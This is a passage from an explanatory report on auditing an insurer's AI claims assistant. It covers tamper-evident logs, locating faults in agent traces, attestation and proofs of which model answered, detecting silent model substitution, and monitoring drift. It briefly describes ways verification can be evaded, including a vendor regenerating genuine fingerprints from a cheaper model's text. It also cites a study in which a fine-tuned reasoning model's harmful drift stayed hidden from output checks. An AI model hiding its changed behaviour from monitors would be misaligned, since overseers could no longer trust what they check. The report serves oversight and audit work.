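The insurer should store the retrieved text itself, or a link to a version that nobody can edit. A link to "clause 14" will lead to the wrong text if someone later rewrites the clause.

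These fields describe one decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that the log should also cover decisions about the system, such as who approved a new prompt, for which customers and on what conditions. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage and the complaint arrives months after the launch. The bank needs to know which version was live and who authorised it, but this information is scattered across configuration files, test records and email threads. The paper recommends that software write an entry automatically whenever a configuration changes, and that every entry carry the same identifiers for the model and the deployment. An auditor can then filter the log by deployment and date.

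### Replaying the record and reproducing the output

With a complete log, the auditor can follow the claim from submission to refusal without running the model, reading what each part of the system received and returned. The auditor can also put the model's stored reply through the insurer's output filter again. The filter is ordinary software, so the same version should give the logged result every time.

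Reproducing the output means running the model again on the logged input and getting the same answer. The insurer can lose this ability through no fault of its own, for instance when the vendor retires the model. Even if the model is still available, the vendor needs the seed and a record of the serving conditions to regenerate an answer exactly. Most of those conditions stay fixed while the service runs, and recording the batch size adds only one number per step to the log.

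Failing to reproduce a logged output is weak evidence that the log is false. Reproducing it is strong evidence that the log is true only if the output is long, because two different models would almost never write the same 200 words but would often give the same one-word answer, such as "refuse".

### How a hash chain reveals later changes

The insurer keeps the log that an auditor uses to judge it, so the auditor needs some assurance that nobody has edited the log. A hash function turns any text into a short code called a hash. Changing a single character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different text with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source logger that does this.

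Here is a chain with three entries. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, claim received | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:01, assistant recommends "refuse" | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 09:20, reviewer lets the refusal stand | a94b | 03f8 |

After the customer complains, an employee changes "refuse" to "refer" in entry 2 so that the refusal looks like the reviewer's own decision. The auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets d210 instead of a94b, which reveals the change. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with d210, it no longer matches the previous hash recorded in entry 3, which is still a94b. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch, because the entry now before entry 3 has a different hash.

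However, the employee can change entry 2 and then recalculate every hash from there to the end, which produces a valid chain with a false history. Deleting only entry 3 also leaves a valid, shorter chain. Replaying the chain therefore can't by itself confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it can. It can if someone outside the insurer holds a copy of the latest hash, called an anchor, and they suggest using an external timestamping service for this. If the insurer had sent 03f8 to such a service on the evening of the decision, the auditor would notice that the rewritten chain ends in a different hash. The employee could still have rewritten the entries unnoticed that afternoon, so frequent anchoring matters.

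Anchors don't help with false entries or with events that nobody logged. If the software sends a temperature of 1 but logs it as 0, the chain preserves the wrong number. Auditors can look for missing entries by comparing the log with records that other people or systems keep. If the payments system shows 10,000 decisions for March and the log contains 9,940, then 60 decisions are missing from the log. Auditors can also compare the log with the vendor's invoice, which shows how many requests the vendor charged for.

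Ojewale and colleagues also caution that a log shows the order of events but not their causes. If someone changed the prompt at 9:00 and the assistant refused the claim at 9:01, the two may be unrelated. The auditor can test this by submitting the claim several times with each version of the prompt.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's trace

A claims agent may make dozens of searches, lookups and calculations before it refuses a claim. Engineers usually record such a run as a trace made up of spans. Each span records one step, such as a model call or a search, with its start and end times and a link to the step that started it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software, has naming conventions for spans that involve AI models, including separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded.

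Even with a complete trace, it is hard to find the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Models in that study found the decisive step in only 25.5% of runs from automatically generated systems and 8.8% of runs from hand-built ones, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026).

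Models are better at naming the agent responsible for a failure than the step where it went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, read whole logs from the hand-built systems and named the right agent 59.8% of the time and the right step 6.9% of the time. These runs involved 5.7 agents on average, and an agent usually acts many times, so naming the agent narrows the search but doesn't identify the mistake. An auditor who accepted "the search agent was at fault" might never discover which of its ten searches missed the relevant clause.

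Later benchmarks use more runs or fuller traces. *CatchBench* (2026) describes one with 12,326 runs in which researchers deliberately introduced the error, so they know where it is. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, whose traces include what each agent received, what it wrote and how it used its tools, according to *ReCast* (2026). *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that full traces improved attribution by up to 76.5% over traces containing only the agents' outputs. If that is a relative gain, it would raise an accuracy of 20% to about 35%, which would still leave most faults unlocated. The improvement is a good reason for the insurer to log inputs as well as outputs.

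Naagarajan and Streif warn that high scores on such tests may mean very little. They studied customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. On their test data, a rule that always blames the last step, without reading the run, was right for 67% to 96% of failures. The rule scored so well because most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing. An omission has no step that ruined the task, so the researchers had labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

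For other failures, they could check the answer by replay, looking for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step, and on these the last-step rule did little better than chance. Several published methods clearly beat simple rules on other test sets, but a vendor that advertises 80% accuracy at finding faulty steps should also report how often picking the last step would have been right.

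Many failures don't have a single faulty step. *CatchBench* describes TRAIL, a collection in which people marked 841 errors in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace. *TelemetrySuffBench* distinguishes the origin of a failure from the first visible deviation and the final symptom. For example, an employee uploads last year's policy to the document store (the origin), the assistant quotes an exclusion that no longer exists (the first visible deviation), and the customer receives a refusal (the final symptom). A trace that starts when the customer's claim arrives doesn't include the upload.

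People wrote the answers for Who&When, so scores on it do not measure how accurate people are. Models still do poorly when researchers simply ask them to identify the faulty step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) examines whether models contain information about that step that is missing from their answers. For now, an auditor can let a model suggest suspicious steps, then test each suggestion by correcting that step and rerunning the agent from there. If the corrected search result leads to payment in most reruns and the original leads to refusal in most, the auditor has evidence that the original result caused the refusal.

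### Tracing an answer to training data

An assistant may also cite a rule that appears nowhere in the log, perhaps because it learned the rule from another insurer's policy during training. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models and within seconds returns documents that contain parts of an answer word for word.

The search requires an index of the full training data. The institute can offer one because it publishes OLMo's data, but most vendors of commercial models keep their training data private. Even with open data, a match shows only that the model could have learned the passage from that document, since the same passage may appear in thousands of others. The search would also find no match if the model learned the rule from documents that word it differently.

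### Signed files and attested machines

The version label in the insurer's log shows only which model the vendor says it ran. Reading the answers does not confirm that this model ran, because a cheaper model can also write a competent refusal. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that identifying a model from its output alone is unreliable. It adds that a routing service could switch models to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the replies.

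Model signing is the simplest safeguard. The publisher calculates a hash of the weight files and signs it with a private key. Anyone who downloads the files can recalculate the hash and check the signature, which takes minutes at most and works for models of any size. An insurer that hosts an open-weight model should do this every time it installs a copy. The insurer still has to trust that the publisher kept the key safe and that the server loads the same files the insurer checked. Signing doesn't help an insurer that rents its model, because the insurer never receives the files.

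Attestation extends the check to the running machine. It relies on chips with a built-in secret key, and works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the machine a random number, so that the vendor cannot reuse an old report.
2. The machine calculates hashes of the software it has loaded and, if the designers included this step, of the model weights.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
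4. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then compares the hashes with those of the system that the auditor tested.

The vendor could still attest one machine and answer from another. To prevent this, the encrypted connection must end inside the attested machine, so that no other machine can read the claim. The hashes are also of little use unless someone the auditor trusts has examined the software they were computed from.

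The auditor has to trust the chip maker and assume that nobody has broken into the hardware. The second assumption deserves attention because the vendor or its cloud provider physically holds the machines. It also matters who decides which software is acceptable. In the confidential inference design that Anthropic describes, this rests with a keyserver, which releases decryption keys only to trusted environments. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the software and run independent keyservers. That would give an outside auditor much better evidence than a keyserver run by the vendor.

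Attestation now adds little computing overhead if the software is configured carefully. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. Protection reduced throughput by 1–3% with careful configuration and by 30–40% with standard serving software, so a vendor that reports a 35% slowdown may not have configured its software properly. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement would be welcome. The largest model in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) has about 30 billion parameters. Larger models need several chips, which must encrypt the traffic between them.

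### Comparing an API with a reference copy

An auditor can test for substitution without the vendor's help if a trusted copy of the model is available. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to the copy many times, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

For example, the auditor asks the copy and the API 200 times each for a random number from 1 to 10. The copy answers "7" 120 times and the API answers "7" 90 times. If both were the same model with the same settings, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 370 tests.

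Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a more general version of this comparison in 2024. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). The services and models have changed since then, so the figure is weak evidence about the market today. The 2026 paper examines whether a model's one-token answers to trivial prompts, like the random numbers above, are stable enough to identify it.

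A difference in answers does not prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose their own temperature, default system prompt and serving software, usually without documenting them. Any of these could reduce the count of sevens from 120 to 90. Its method therefore tries to allow for an unknown temperature and looks for answers containing tokens the advertised model would be very unlikely to choose.

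Partial substitution is harder to detect. Suppose the provider sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model. The API's expected share of sevens falls from 60% to 58.5%, rather than to 45%. Detecting this with the same confidence would take about 19,000 answers from each side, nearly 100 times as many as before. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier method that could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight prompts. It also cites research concluding that software-only tests are unreliable against subtle substitutions. The two findings are compatible because telling two model families apart is much easier than noticing that a tenth of the answers come from a compressed copy.

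The insurer's vendor has not published its model's weights, so the auditor has no reference copy. The auditor can still send identical requests through the audit account and the insurer's live account and compare the answers. If the answers differ more than chance would explain, the test results may not apply to customers.

### Fingerprints of the model's activations

A provider can also supply evidence from the model's activations. With *TOPLOC*, a method published in 2025, the provider saves a compressed fingerprint with each answer, recording which activations in the last hidden layer were largest and their values. A verifier with the same weights runs the answer through the model and checks that the activations roughly match. This is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the words at once instead of one by one.

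For Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, the fingerprints take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the full values would need. In the TOPLOC paper's own experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. However, *DiFR* (2025) found that TOPLOC's single threshold failed to detect minor changes such as quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. Since quantization is one of the most likely ways for a provider to cut costs, an auditor should test the threshold on a quantized copy before relying on it.

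*DiFR* also describes a way to cheat that no threshold can detect. A vendor could have a cheaper model write the refusal, then run the advertised model over the finished text to get genuine fingerprints. The check would pass because it shows only that the activations match the text, not that the advertised model wrote it. The verifier also needs the model's weights. The insurer's vendor might give them to an independent laboratory, which the insurer would then have to trust.

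### Proving that a particular model gave the answer

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker or give anyone the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that ties it to one set of weights. It then sends each answer with a proof that a model with those weights produced it.

The verifier can check the proof with much less work than running the model because random checks expose errors in large calculations. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C:

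A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

The last number should be 50. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies each side by them:

B × r = (17, 23), so A × (B × r) = (63, 143)
C × r = (63, 145)

The results differ, so the claim is false. For large matrices, this check takes far fewer steps than multiplying A by B. A false claim has almost no chance of passing if the random numbers come from a huge range. Real proof systems combine related checks for every step of the model, without giving the verifier the matrices.

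Until recently, proving which model produced an output was far too slow for a large model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

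FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing about the weights, and a vendor with a private model could use them.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for smaller models and longer texts. On one chip, the system proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds, and a 16,384-token sequence in 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on Solberg's own software and, for the shorter text, about 90 times as long as running it on a faster standard set-up. A 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public prices. If our insurer hosted that model and each claim took 4,096 tokens, proving all 10,000 claims in a month would cost about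 $640 and produce 1.4 terabytes of proofs. Proving a random sample of 300 claims would cost about $19.

The two systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stopped and which random draws it used. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof, by default, covers only the most likely next token after the text. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that has been cut short can still pass as complete. A default FlashProve proof would be enough for an assistant that answers only "refuse" at a temperature of zero, but not for one that writes its reasons at a temperature of 1.

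Both systems also require the provider to serve a slightly different model. A proof needs arithmetic with one exact result, so both systems replace the usual rounded numbers with integers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Many of these differences may be harmless, but the auditor has to run the consistency tests on the integer version because the proofs cover that version.

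The software that makes and checks proofs may contain errors too. FlashProve's developers proved its main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but Pogorelec reports that they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

Checking only a sample of the calculation takes less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the activations, then reveals a few of them with the weights needed to recalculate them. For Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system, zkLLM. The evidence is weaker than a full proof because a small change may fall outside the sample. The client also sees some of the weights each time.

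| Check | What the auditor has to trust | Cost | Largest model in published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed files | The publisher's key; the server loads the checked file | Minutes per copy | No practical limit |
| Attestation | The chip maker, the hardware and the reviewed software | 1–3% of throughput if well configured | About 30 billion parameters in the H100 benchmark |
| Comparing outputs | The reference copy; the provider does not recognise the test | Hundreds to many thousands of queries | Any model with a reference copy |
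| TOPLOC | A verifier who holds the weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a rerun | 8 billion parameters for the storage figure |
| Sable | The cryptography and the software | 41–50 times normal running time for the 32.5-billion model | About 33 billion parameters |
| FlashProve | The cryptography and the software | 72–94 times normal GPU time | 400 billion parameters |

To connect any of these checks to an audit, the auditor records the model's hash or commitment when running the tests, then checks that live claims refer to the same one. The auditor must compare the system prompt separately, because the prompt is part of the input to a proof, and the proof remains valid even if the insurer has replaced the prompt since the audit. Proof of the model's identity also doesn't show whether the model treats the two neighbours with the burst pipe alike.

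### Full logs, privacy and trade secrets

A complete log can also expose sensitive information. A household insurance claim may contain photographs of someone's home, bank details and a mention of an illness, and keeping all this in a log for years creates another copy that could be stolen. Vendors may also consider their filters and routing rules to be trade secrets. These are good reasons to limit access to the log, but each limit also reduces what an auditor can check.

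Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive text out of the shared log. The chain contains only hashes and redacted summaries, while the full text is kept in a separate store with stricter access. If a customer is entitled to have data erased, the insurer can delete the text without breaking the chain. Afterwards, however, nobody can reconstruct the decision, because the text cannot be recovered from its hash, which can only confirm that a surviving copy is genuine.

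Hashes of short facts also give little privacy. The UK has fewer than two million postcodes in use, so anyone with an ordinary computer can hash them all in seconds and see which one matches. If the calculation includes a secret key, only someone who has the key can do this.

Redaction can remove details an auditor needs. If the insurer deletes postcodes before logging, the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the assistant treated one neighbourhood more harshly. It is safer to keep such details in the restricted store and let a few people use them for defined tests. According to VDE, the draft international standard on logging similarly lets outsiders receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and deletion when they no longer need them. Ojewale and colleagues also recommend logging every time someone reads the records, and warn against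 using the records for surveillance of staff or customers.

One proposal for protecting trade secrets is to use signed pointers. The vendor keeps its internal record but gives the insurer a signed reference to it, with a few harmless fields such as the model version and a hash. If a dispute reaches a court or regulator, the vendor can't substitute a different record without being detected. Until then, the auditor knows that a record exists but can't see what it shows, such as whether a filter blocked half the answer.

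Zero-knowledge proofs protect the weights better, but not every proof is zero-knowledge. Solberg warns that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal the weights of a private model. At 10,000 claims a month, the insurer would reach that number in less than two months. A Sable proof that covers several requests also reveals all of their prompts to everyone who checks it, so a customer who verified one claim could read the prompts for other people's claims.

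Some vendors offer instead to keep no customer data. Customers have had to trust that they do this, and *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes why that is risky. In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, including for requests that were supposed to leave no data behind. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 endpoints from its list of those eligible for such requests. A vendor that keeps its promise will have no record of which model version answered or what its filters did. An insurer that signs such a contract should therefore require the vendor to return those details with every answer, and should store them itself.

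## How deployed systems change over time

An auditor who tests the claims assistant before release chooses which claims to submit and when. After release, customers send claims the auditor did not foresee, and the system may have changed since it passed. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls this evidence decay, meaning that a conclusion reached at release can go out of date even if the system never fails a release test. An auditor can observe the system in use to learn which claims arrive and how the current configuration handles them.

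### Four causes of change

| Cause | Example | What the insurer can see for itself |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | A storm brings 2,000 roof claims in a month | The claims in its own log |
| New model version | The vendor replaces the model behind a name | The version label, if the vendor changes it |
| Changed prompt or document store | An employee uploads this year's policy wording | Its own record of changes |
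| Changed serving infrastructure | The vendor moves requests to different servers | Usually nothing |

Suppose the assistant refused 10% of claims in June and refuses 15% in September. To find the cause, the auditor resubmits 500 logged June claims with June's prompt and policy documents. If the recommendations differ from the logged ones more often than they did when identical claims were repeated in June, the vendor has probably changed something. The auditor then submits the same claims with September's prompt and documents, and any further differences probably come from the insurer's own changes. If neither run shows a difference, the new claims probably explain the rise, perhaps because the policy excludes much of the storm damage.

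It is harder to tell whether a change comes from a new model or from the vendor's servers. The version label may not show which, so the insurer may have to ask the vendor.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known study of drift, meaning a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or performance, is now history. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's results included:

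| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removal of any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Critics objected that part of the decline came from formatting, and the two rows on code support that objection. The June version put quotation marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the quotation marks removed, it solved more problems than the March version had. The change was still a fault for any company whose software ran the code directly.

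Most of the drop in GPT-4's score on prime numbers seems to come from a change in how it followed an instruction. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step, which the June version had stopped doing. When the researchers left out that request, even the March version scored only 59.6%. The June version called 98.7% of the 1,000 numbers composite, although half were prime, so its score was close to what it would have got by always giving that answer.

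The most useful result for auditors is how many individual answers changed. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% and 7.0% of answers changed, which is good evidence that the larger difference between versions was real.

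### Changes under an unchanged name

The 2023 study compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in models whose names stayed the same. They monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is a model as offered by one provider) from ten providers. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. They flagged a change when the averages for two successive days differed far more than usual.

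Over more than four months, researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. The method cannot show whether a provider changed the model or the chips running it, and a shift in the probabilities it measures need not change any claim the model makes.

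In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up method that needs no probabilities. They search for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then make it choose the same one every time. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice that Together AI, a hosting company, had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The endpoints were mostly cheap services, so the rate may not apply to the insurer's vendor. But at their average prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint, so the insurer could easily afford to run its own.

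*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how a year of changes affects an audit result. In September 2025, four models from different providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Each made 5,400 decisions on the same pitch, in which only the founder's name, gender and university varied. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service.

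GPT-4.1 still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the gap had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The advantage for French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed more than chance would explain, although no single change passed the strictest test. The 2025 responses lack a record of which model the provider served.

The successors to the other three models also favoured elite founders, though not always in the same way. DeepSeek's older model mostly gave them larger sums, while its successor funded them much more often than other founders. The gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. The gap in amounts among funded founders fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an auditor who tracked only those amounts would have reported an improvement.

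Two smaller reports describe changes in model behavior under version names that are supposed to stay fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude identifier that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One component of the measured bias halved while a related one stayed the same, and the model began to refuse two questions. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that was strong in May 2026 but exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same dated version of GPT-4o. The paper concludes that OpenAI updated the model without announcing it. This may be right, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce eight exact zeros, and OpenAI has not confirmed an update.

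Some apparent drift comes from the test. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items every day before the US midterm elections. Scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. But the items also appeared in a different order each day, and the paper gives this as the most likely reason for the larger difference between days.

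### Three faults that degraded Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail how serving infrastructure caused drift. Three faults overlapped in August and September 2025, though the models had not changed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing fault starts sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs |
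| 25–26 August | Updates introduce two more faults, in how the servers generate and select tokens |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads traffic sends more requests to the wrong servers |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing fault affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the update that corrupted some answers |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and reverses the token-selection update for Claude Haiku 3.5 |
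| 12 September | Anthropic reverses the same update for Claude Opus 3 |
| 16 September | The routing fix is complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud, but not yet on Amazon Bedrock |

The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English question could get an answer with a Thai word in it. The third was in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the best one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could come or go when engineers switched on debugging tools.

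The routing fault affected customers unequally. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Their later messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. On Amazon Bedrock, the fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. An auditor testing through Bedrock would have learned very little about what customers of Anthropic's own API were getting.

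Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final result may still pass. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Users' complaints rose on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine traffic change. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page, that it had identified the causes.

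A small test would probably have missed the early stage too. Suppose the claims assistant had used Sonnet 4, and one in five misrouted claims got a different recommendation. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, only 0.16% of recommendations would change, and an auditor who submitted 300 claims would have a 62% chance of seeing no changed recommendations (0.9984³⁰⁰). If all 300 claims went to the same server, either none or all of them might be misrouted.

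Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and develop tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones. Both measures address the causes it found, but it acknowledged it still needs reports from users.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a comparable case from spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make it faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. It had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

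Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The new instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop in one evaluation only after it removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The deletion bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle.

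The API was unaffected, so these changes would not have reached our insurer's assistant. But the insurer writes its own system prompt and chooses its own settings, so it could easily make similar mistakes. For example, an instruction to keep reasons under 50 words might seem to affect only style and still alter some recommendations.

### Monitoring with a fixed set of claims

To monitor its assistant, the insurer can resubmit the same 1,000 claims every month and compare the answers, but it first needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses several checks from laboratory measurement. One compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference beyond noise. Another changes the model by known amounts to find the smallest change the test can detect. If the test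 detects nothing, the report should state how large a change the test could have missed.

Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and found that the resulting drift affected only some kinds of behaviour, so an overall score could miss it. One of the models reasoned before answering, and even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The insurer should therefore run its fixed claims with the reasoning setting it uses in live operation, and run them again before changing that setting.

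A fixed set cannot reveal new kinds of claims, so the insurer also needs to watch live results. For outputs that fall into categories, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) names the population stability index as part of the standard monitoring toolkit. The index compares each category's share in two periods:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the insurer's 10,000 monthly recommendations divide as follows.

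| Recommendation | July | August | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 70% | 60% | −0.10 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70) = 0.015 |
| Refuse | 10% | 18% | 0.08 × ln(0.18 ÷ 0.10) = 0.047 |
| Refer | 20% | 22% | 0.02 × ln(0.22 ÷ 0.20) = 0.002 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.064 |

Under a common rule of thumb in credit scoring, an index below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift. By that rule, the insurer has nothing to investigate, even though monthly refusals have risen from 1,000 to 1,800. With this many independent claims, chance alone would produce an index of only about 0.0004. The insurer should therefore base its alarm threshold on the normal variation between its own months and add a separate limit for refusals.

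The index also misses changes that cancel out. Suppose the insurer runs its 1,000 fixed claims in July and again in August:

| July recommendation | August: pay | August: refuse | August: refer | July total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 640 | 40 | 20 | 700 |
| Refuse | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Refer | 20 | 10 | 170 | 200 |
| August total | 700 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

The totals are identical, so the index is zero, but 140 recommendations have changed, including half of July's refusals. The insurer can detect this only by comparing the answers claim by claim. If two runs on the same day normally differ on 30 claims, 140 is strong evidence of a change.

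### When an audit conclusion expires

A conclusion about the past, such as the finding that July's log was complete, still holds after the system changes, but the 1% limit on reversals may not, because the insurer wants to rely on it for future claims.

*Beyond Component Testing* uses the term "evidence freshness" for the age and continued validity of evidence relative to the claim it supports. A two-year-old test of an unchanged calculator may still be valid, while yesterday's test of the claims assistant may be out of date if someone replaced the policy documents overnight. Recent evidence can also be invalid for other reasons, such as a badly chosen sample. The criteria also need checking, since a new policy may make last year's correct answers wrong.

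*The Verification Tax* (2026) proposes a way to calculate an expiry date:

time until expiry = tolerated change ÷ rate of drift

The formula uses calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a medical system can tolerate a change of 0.02 and drifts by at most 0.01 a month, the evidence remains valid for two months. With the paper's illustrative figures for financial trading, it remains valid for 17 hours. The formula helps with gradual change, such as a slow shift in the kinds of claims customers send. It would not have helped on 29 August 2025, when a routine traffic change made an existing fault much worse.

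Audits done at fixed intervals can become outdated before the next one is due. New York City requires employers to commission independent bias audits of AI hiring tools, and employers can use the result as evidence for up to a year. Facchini found that model providers promise between zero and six months' notice of changes, so a model can change or disappear well within that year. Facchini recommends new audits when the model changes, a version record with every response, and audits that cover a whole class of models.

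Auditing a class of models can help decide what to look for in a new one. All 16 of Facchini's model runs favoured founders from elite universities, so an auditor should expect a new model to do so too. But the size of the effect varied too much for one model's result to replace a test of another.

The insurer could combine a time limit with triggers. It might state in its audit report that the 1% limit lapses after six months, or earlier if the model, prompt, policy documents or reasoning setting changes, or if the monthly run of fixed claims exceeds its alarm level. A trigger need not be a "substantial modification" under EU law. After a small prompt change, the insurer might need to repeat only the audit's consistency tests.

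### What version pinning and change notices solve

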